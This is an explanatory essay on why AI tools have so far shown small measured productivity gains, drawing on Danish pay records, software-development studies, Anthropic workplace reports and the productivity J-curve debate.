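A saving of 1.3 hours is about 3% of a 40-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) also report an average time saving of about 3% in Denmark, but they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out effects larger than 1%. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), their March 2026 update, rules out only effects larger than 2%.

The main survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They work in 11 occupations that suit AI chatbots, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard matched the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots:

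effect = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay.

If pay rises by 6% for both chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effect is zero, even if users already earned more. The comparison works only if pay in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard checked whether pay in the two groups had changed similarly before the release. They also found no effect on people who used chatbots every day, people who reported large benefits, or people whose employers encouraged use.

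Pay is an indirect measure of productivity, though. If a chatbot makes someone 3% more productive and the employer passes on half of the gain, pay rises by 1.5%. The 2026 estimates can't rule out a pay rise of that size. They also can't detect a gain that an employer shares equally between users and non-users.

Very little of the time saved became free time. Users could give more than one answer, and about 85% said they spent the time on other tasks, around 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure time. Hours at work could therefore stay the same even if people got more done.

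Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots or provided tools or training, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks. Checking AI output and dealing with rules and ethics made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting AI into the workplace made up another 26%. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

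These records don't cover the AI agents of 2026, so they are poor evidence of how AI affects pay now. They still show that people can report benefits for two years without any visible change in their pay.

Companies have also noticed little change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covers businesses in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. According to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary, many companies had adopted generative AI but perceived limited effects on employment or revenue productivity (revenue relative to the resources a company uses). Revenue can stay flat even when people produce more, for example if competitors have the same tools and everyone lowers their prices.

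### Why faster tasks produce less than expected

Saving time is most likely to raise output when each completed task is a finished product. Customer support is an example, because once a worker has solved a customer's problem, nobody else has to approve the solution or combine it with other work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used data from 2020 and 2021 to study support workers who received suggested replies from an early AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and novices gained the most.

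Software is different because other people usually review code before a company uses it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, and compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding assistants, unlike agents, only suggest code while a person writes.

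| Change after a company adopted the tool | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes to the code | +9% | +20% |
| Submissions for review | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | No significant change | No significant change |

For assistants, only the 9% rise in saved changes is statistically significant. For agents, all three increases in code are significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, but not a smaller one. Chen and Stratton also checked whether companies were completing fewer but larger tasks and found no sign of it.

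With agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of the code needed revision. Suppose, for example, that a change to a program takes two hours to write and one hour to review. If people write 30% more per hour, the writing takes 1.54 hours and the whole job takes 2.54 hours instead of three, so the same team can finish 18% more changes. But if reviewing the new code takes 1.3 hours, the job takes 2.84 hours and the gain falls to 6%.

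The example assumes that people can switch freely between writing and reviewing. If only two senior engineers may approve changes and both are already fully occupied, faster writing lengthens the review queue but doesn't increase the amount of finished work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar loss at each stage, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. More new products reached popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Faster review would not fix that last problem, because people have limited time to try new apps.

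The gain in releases looks too large to fit Chen and Stratton's results, but the two studies measure different things. Chen and Stratton compared whole companies, which include engineers who rarely use AI, so their averages should be lower. A release can also contain many completed tasks or only a small correction, so counting releases is different from counting tasks.

Anthropic's workforce may be an early example of what happens when agents do much more of the work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. But even employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

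*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic occurred because an agent needed human input. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Faster individual work may require more coordination, because people have more results to discuss and more decisions to make.

Anthropic sells the agents it describes, and demand for its products may explain some of the extra sales. Wilmers and colleagues partly address this by following the same employees over time, and they find that output rose as employees adopted new tools. But the models improved and the company changed during the same period, so the effect of adoption is hard to isolate.

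### Companies that changed how they work

If review or coordination limits output, a company may have to reorganise the work before it benefits from faster tasks. Someone who can draft three proposals a day gains little if a committee approves one each month. The company could let that person approve small proposals alone, or ask the committee to set rules in advance and review only unusual cases.

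Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech report on the interviews, adds that they covered nearly 300 uses of AI. Tools that fitted into existing routines mostly brought almost no benefit, and the people who had to check the results were the bottleneck.

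This fits the trial at 66 companies, in which people changed how they handled email but not how they held meetings. Chen and Stratton's findings also suggest that checking is an obstacle. The agreement is useful because these studies used very different methods.

But the interviews can't show that reorganisation caused the larger gains. A company is more likely to change people's roles around a tool that already works well, so in some cases the gains may have led to the reorganisation. Managers who restructured a department also have a reason to describe the result as a success.

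Few companies in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reported layoffs in the United States because of AI, although most said they were hiring less. Contractors, especially those abroad, lost work first. The sample included law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers and trucking companies, but the selection adds some uncertainty because Anthropic chose them for variety and did not try to represent the whole economy. All were Anthropic customers, and companies that tried Claude and gave it up would not have been included.

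A company could test the effect of reorganisation by giving every team the same agents, randomly choosing half the teams to adopt new approval rules as well, and counting finished work after six months. If only the teams with new rules finished more work, the company would know that buying better tools was not enough on its own.

Encouraging and training workers to use chatbots may not count as reorganising work, because workers can learn to write faster while the same people still have to read the results. At Danish workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots and provided both a company chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard still found no effect on employment or total pay at these workplaces.

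### Delay or a lasting limit

The workplace evidence suggests only a small effect on the whole economy so far. Suppose 40% of a country's workers use AI and each saves 3% of their time. Together they save 1.2% of all working hours. If half of that time becomes useful output, productivity rises by 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2% a year, which an ordinary change in business conditions could easily hide.

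Economists disagree about whether the effect will stay small. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 forecast by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Over the forecast's ten years, the gain would total less than 1%.

Economists who expect larger gains often describe a productivity J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Suppose a company's employees save 3% of their time with AI but spend 5% on training, setting up new procedures and connecting software. These investments don't count as output, so the company seems to produce 2% less. A few years later, employees might save 8% and spend only 1% on such work, so output would be 7% higher than at the start. Robert Solow made a similar observation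 in 1987, when he wrote that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Some of the Danish evidence supports this explanation. A quarter of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace, which should bring benefits later. The records also end before agents became common, and the best current tools probably save more time than the 3% average. If Anthropic's customers are right about reorganisation, many companies have not yet made the changes that bring the largest gains.

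The software evidence is harder to explain by delay alone. Chen and Stratton's data run until March 2026 and include agents, yet the extra code did not lead to a similar increase in finished work. If reviewing takes a third of the time, as in the earlier example, a team can become at most three times as productive, even if writing code is instant. The maximum is lower if the extra code is harder to review.

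AI could remove that limit by doing the reviewing too, if reviewers trusted its decisions. The researchers MIT Sloan interviewed expect better models to ease such bottlenecks. But when the Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge on freelance projects, the judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. A company that relied on such a judge would release more products, including many its customers would reject.

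Delay is therefore a good explanation where a company can change its own approval rules, train its staff or build reliable tests. It is less convincing where output depends on other people's attention, as with the new apps that did not bring more downloads. If delay is the main problem, finished work should begin to catch up with drafts and code as companies adapt, but if the limit is lasting, better models will mostly widen the gap. A manager can track this gap in one team by counting both what the team drafts and what customers or other departments use, such as signed contracts or released features.
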